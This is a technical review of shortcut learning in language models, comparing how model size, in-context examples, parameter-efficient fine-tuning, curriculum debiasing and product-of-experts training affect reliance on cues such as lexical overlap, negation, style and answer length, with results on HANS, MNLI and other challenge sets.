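Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning. Their clearest evidence comes from prompts with three MNLI examples. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, accuracy fell from 59.5% for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) to 12.4% for the middle one and 3.1% for the largest. On constituent pairs, it fell from 33.1% to 12.1% and then 1.6%.

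Results on the entailed halves weaken this conclusion. The smallest model correctly labelled only 53.3% of entailed subsequence pairs and 55.9% of entailed constituent pairs, while the largest correctly labelled almost all of them. Averaged over both halves and both heuristics, the smallest scored 50% and the largest 51%, so neither could separate entailed from non-entailed pairs at the threshold it used. The largest model followed the overlap heuristic consistently, while the smallest answered almost at random.

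The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one on MNLI but not on HANS overall. With instructions alone, both averaged about 71% across the six HANS categories. The larger model was better on both entailed and non-entailed lexical overlap pairs but much worse on non-entailed constituent pairs.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found a more favourable effect of size, with larger models in each family doing better on HANS. It tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three models from Mistral. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The prompt gave each possible label a letter, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the answer. Accuracy was poor without examples, rose considerably with one, and levelled off at about ten.

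Madaan and colleagues also pretrained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, less than a full training run. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS, and the 70-billion one soon outperformed it on most of the benchmarks. A search for eight-token sequences shared by HANS and the pretraining data found almost none, so the models had probably not memorised the test pairs, though such a search could miss sentences built from the same templates with different nouns. The paper doesn't report the two halves of HANS separately, so part of the improvement could again come from a shift in how often the models answered "entailment".

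Their hardest test was ANLI (Adversarial NLI), for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a strong classifier. No model exceeded 70% on its most difficult round. ANLI isn't built around a particular shortcut, so low scores on it aren't evidence of one. Some errors on NLI data also reflect disagreement between people. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. On a subset of MNLI with 100 human judgements per pair, replacing the original labels with the majority judgement raised the model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%.

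### Negation, position and style

For the negation test, Yuan and colleagues added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it predicted contradiction more often, as a model that relies on the negation shortcut would. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 58.3%.

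Distraction may explain part of this drop. The position test adds a phrase without a negation, such as "and true is true", five times at the start or end of one of the sentences. Adding such phrases to the end of the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 71.2%, apparently with the reasoning prompt. If that prompt was used, about 10 of the 23 points lost with negation could come from adding any irrelevant text. The comparison is rough because the negated phrase is added only once.

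The style test is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues used a style-transfer model to rewrite the premises in biblical English, and GPT-4 scored 70.0% on the result. The rewriting may have changed some meanings, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 had learned to link biblical style with a label. Lower accuracy on unusual text can show that a classifier is fragile without showing that it relies on a shortcut.

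When prompted for their confidence, the models rarely gave a figure below 60%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on the altered sets. Users therefore can't rely on stated confidence to catch these errors. Yuan and colleagues also scored the models' explanations for internal consistency, using another NLI classifier to detect contradictions between steps. GPT-4's explanations scored 34.7% on ordinary pairs and 57.0% on the negation pairs, where it was far less accurate, so this score seems to be a poor guide to reasoning. The classifier used for scoring may also rely on shortcuts.

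### Misleading examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can introduce a shortcut without changing the model's weights. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call such shortcuts "acquired". They distinguish them from "instinctive" shortcuts, such as a preference for the first answer option, which a model has before it sees any examples. If every example that mentions a city has a negative label and every example that mentions a country has a positive one, a model may label new texts by the kind of place they mention. Word overlap, writing style and the most frequent label among the examples can have similar effects.

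GPT-3.5-Turbo's results in Shortcut Suite show how much a few examples matter:

| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 63 |
| Three from MNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 | 59 |
| From the challenge set itself | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 | 72 |

Adding three random MNLI pairs to the prompt made the model answer "entailment" far more often. Examples from the challenge set raised average accuracy by 9 points compared with no examples, and accuracy also rose on the negation, position and style sets. Yuan and colleagues say that even these examples made the model do worse, and they infer that shortcuts from pretraining outweigh what a model can learn from a prompt. But accuracy fell only on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, by 2 and 5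 points. A few well-chosen examples therefore seem to help a prompted model, much as bias-conflicting examples help in training.

In their survey, Song and colleagues report that many studies found larger models more prone to both kinds of shortcuts. One explanation they give is that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from examples. This would also let them learn misleading links, so the choice of examples may matter more as models grow.

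### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often train only a small addition to it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

With $d = k = 768$ and $r = 8$, this means training about 12,000 numbers rather than 590,000. An *adapter* instead inserts small trainable layers between the existing ones.

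Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Debiasing*, found that BERT with fewer trainable weights still learned the bias-aligned examples quickly but learned the bias-conflicting ones much more slowly. This is the opposite of what one might expect if changing fewer weights preserved more of what the network learned in pretraining. MNLI accuracy barely changed, while HANS accuracy fell almost to chance.

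Their remedy is to control which examples the network sees in each epoch. A bias model with 4 million parameters gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the chance of drawing that example in epoch $t$ of $T$ is

$$P_i = \alpha\, p_i^{\,S}, \qquad S = \beta - \frac{2t}{T}$$

where α and β are settings. Take β = 1, one example with $p_i = 0.9$ and another with $p_i = 0.05$. At the start $S$ is 1, and the network is 18 times as likely to see the first example as the second. Halfway through, both are equally likely. By the end $S$ is −1, and the second is 18 times as likely as the first. Lee and colleagues reason that the bias-aligned examples teach some of the task as well as the shortcut, and that the later epochs then correct the reliance on the shortcut.

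| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | QQP challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights | 84.6 | 62.5 | 85.6 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 33.4 |
| BERT, adapter | 82.6 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 34.5 |
| BERT, adapter with curriculum | 84.1 | 64.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 | 90.5 | 39.7 |
| BERT, LoRA | 83.6 | 51.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 | 90.0 | 34.1 |
| BERT, LoRA with curriculum | 84.3 | 58.2 | 88.6 | 63.7 | 91.1 | 41.5 |
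| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), all weights | 87.8 | 67.8 | 88.1 | 64.5 | 89.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2, LoRA | 86.0 | 61.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 89.1 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2, LoRA with curriculum | 86.3 | 65.1 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 89.5 | 49.9 |

The curriculum raised accuracy on every challenge set without lowering it on ordinary data, but for BERT with LoRA it recovered only part of the accuracy lost on HANS. The gains were smaller with Llama, where full fine-tuning still gave the best HANS score. LoRA did not always reduce accuracy, since Llama scored almost 8 points higher on the QQP challenge set with plain LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

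Ordering the examples isn't enough by itself. In one variant, Lee and colleagues kept the early examples in the training set and gradually added harder ones. BERT with an adapter then scored 50.7% on HANS, so the benefit seems to depend on reducing the share of bias-aligned examples later in training. In its final epochs, the method closely resembles reweighting.

*EDGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient instead of the data. It computes the ordinary gradient and a second one that gives more weight to examples that are already easy for the network, which exaggerates the shortcut. For a single example the two gradients point in the same direction, but over a batch they diverge. The method takes the direction midway between them as the part they share, treats what remains of the second gradient as bias, and subtracts it from the first. In models fine-tuned on SNLI, it raised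 accuracy on HANS only from 58.5% to 60.0%. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 88.1%.

### Which cues do larger classifiers still learn?

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on data with artificial shortcuts. In its emotion dataset, for instance, the word "honestly" appeared in no neutral texts, a third of amused texts, two thirds of joyful texts and all excited texts. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost on the reversed set.

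| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| "Honestly" or a synonym | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Mention of a country or a city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal or casual language | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |

The larger models almost ignored the country or city, which appeared in a separate sentence about where the author wrote the text. But they depended heavily on style, which runs through every sentence and is harder to ignore. Size alone did not reliably protect models. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 56 points on "honestly", compared with 4 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 31 for BERT. The 56-point loss was not statistically significant, so it probably varied greatly between runs.

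Existing debiasing methods didn't solve the problem. BERT with automatic feature reweighting, a form of last-layer retraining, still lost 34 to 49 points on the emotion data. A method that first selects the relevant sentences lost almost nothing on the country and city shortcut, because it could leave out the sentence with the place name. But it did worse than BERT on the style shortcut in the Yelp reviews.

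Misinformation detectors show the same weakness. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite true and false texts with different vocabulary, tone or sentiment. They paired each style with one label in training and reversed the pairing in the test set. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets.

| Detector | Ordinary data | Word choice | Tone | Sentiment |
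|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 52.6 |
| BERT, trained | 78.1 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| CATCH, a debiasing method | 78.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 17.0 |

DeBERTa's stronger pretraining gave it little protection against shortcuts. Wan and colleagues froze both BERT and DeBERTa and trained only a small network on top, so full fine-tuning might have given a different result. They conclude that prompted models are robust to shortcuts, but those models were never given the training data, so they could not learn the pairing from it. Their accuracy on ordinary texts was also far lower.

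Rewriting the texts again before both training and testing helped more than the debiasing methods did. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy under the word-choice shortcut from 7.0% to 63.4%, still well below its accuracy on ordinary data. Where there was no effective shortcut to remove, rewriting lowered accuracy by a few points.

### Reward models

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. It usually learns from pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred, so it is in effect a classifier of pairs. If people often prefer the longer answer, length is a potential shortcut. *UNMASK* searched such data and found that length, formatting and apologies predicted people's choices in most categories.

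Product of experts (PoE) extends naturally to this case. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers and $b$ is a length-only model's log-odds that A wins, then training would use

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$$

where σ is the logistic function, and the reward model would later score answers without $b$. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the time and the reward model starts with equal scores. Under standard training, every comparison pushes the winner's score up with a force of 0.5, so longer answers gain 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. With PoE, the force is 0.3 when the longer answer wins and 0.7 when the shorter one does, and the average gain from length is zero.

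Using PoE to correct for length is right only if length has no value of its own. If people prefer longer answers partly because they are more complete, PoE can remove some of the credit those answers deserve. A larger reward model doesn't avoid this problem, because the preference data alone may not show whether people valued the length or the content.

### A test of scale

Larger pretrained models seem to rely less on shortcuts that a better grasp of grammar can overcome, such as lexical overlap, and on cues that are easy to separate from the rest of the text. There is less evidence that scale has weakened the negation shortcut or cues spread through a whole text, such as style. If the training data contain no exceptions to a cue, there may be nothing to steer even a very capable model toward the intended rule.

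To measure the effect of scale directly, researchers could fine-tune several sizes of one current model family on the same task with the same shortcut. They would vary the share of bias-conflicting training examples from zero to 10% and compare standard training with one or two debiasing methods at every size. They would need new challenge sets because HANS has been public since 2019, and newer models' training data may include it or papers about it. The evaluation should cover both the entailed and non-entailed examples in each set, with decision thresholds chosen so that all models have the same accuracy on the entailed examples.

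If Tu and colleagues are right, larger models should need fewer exceptions to the shortcut to reach the same accuracy, but no model should do well without any exceptions unless it already tends to learn the intended rule. Developers could rely on scale if the benefit of debiasing disappeared as models grew, even with very few exceptions. If the benefit stayed the same, they would still need to debias the largest models or collect more exceptions for them.
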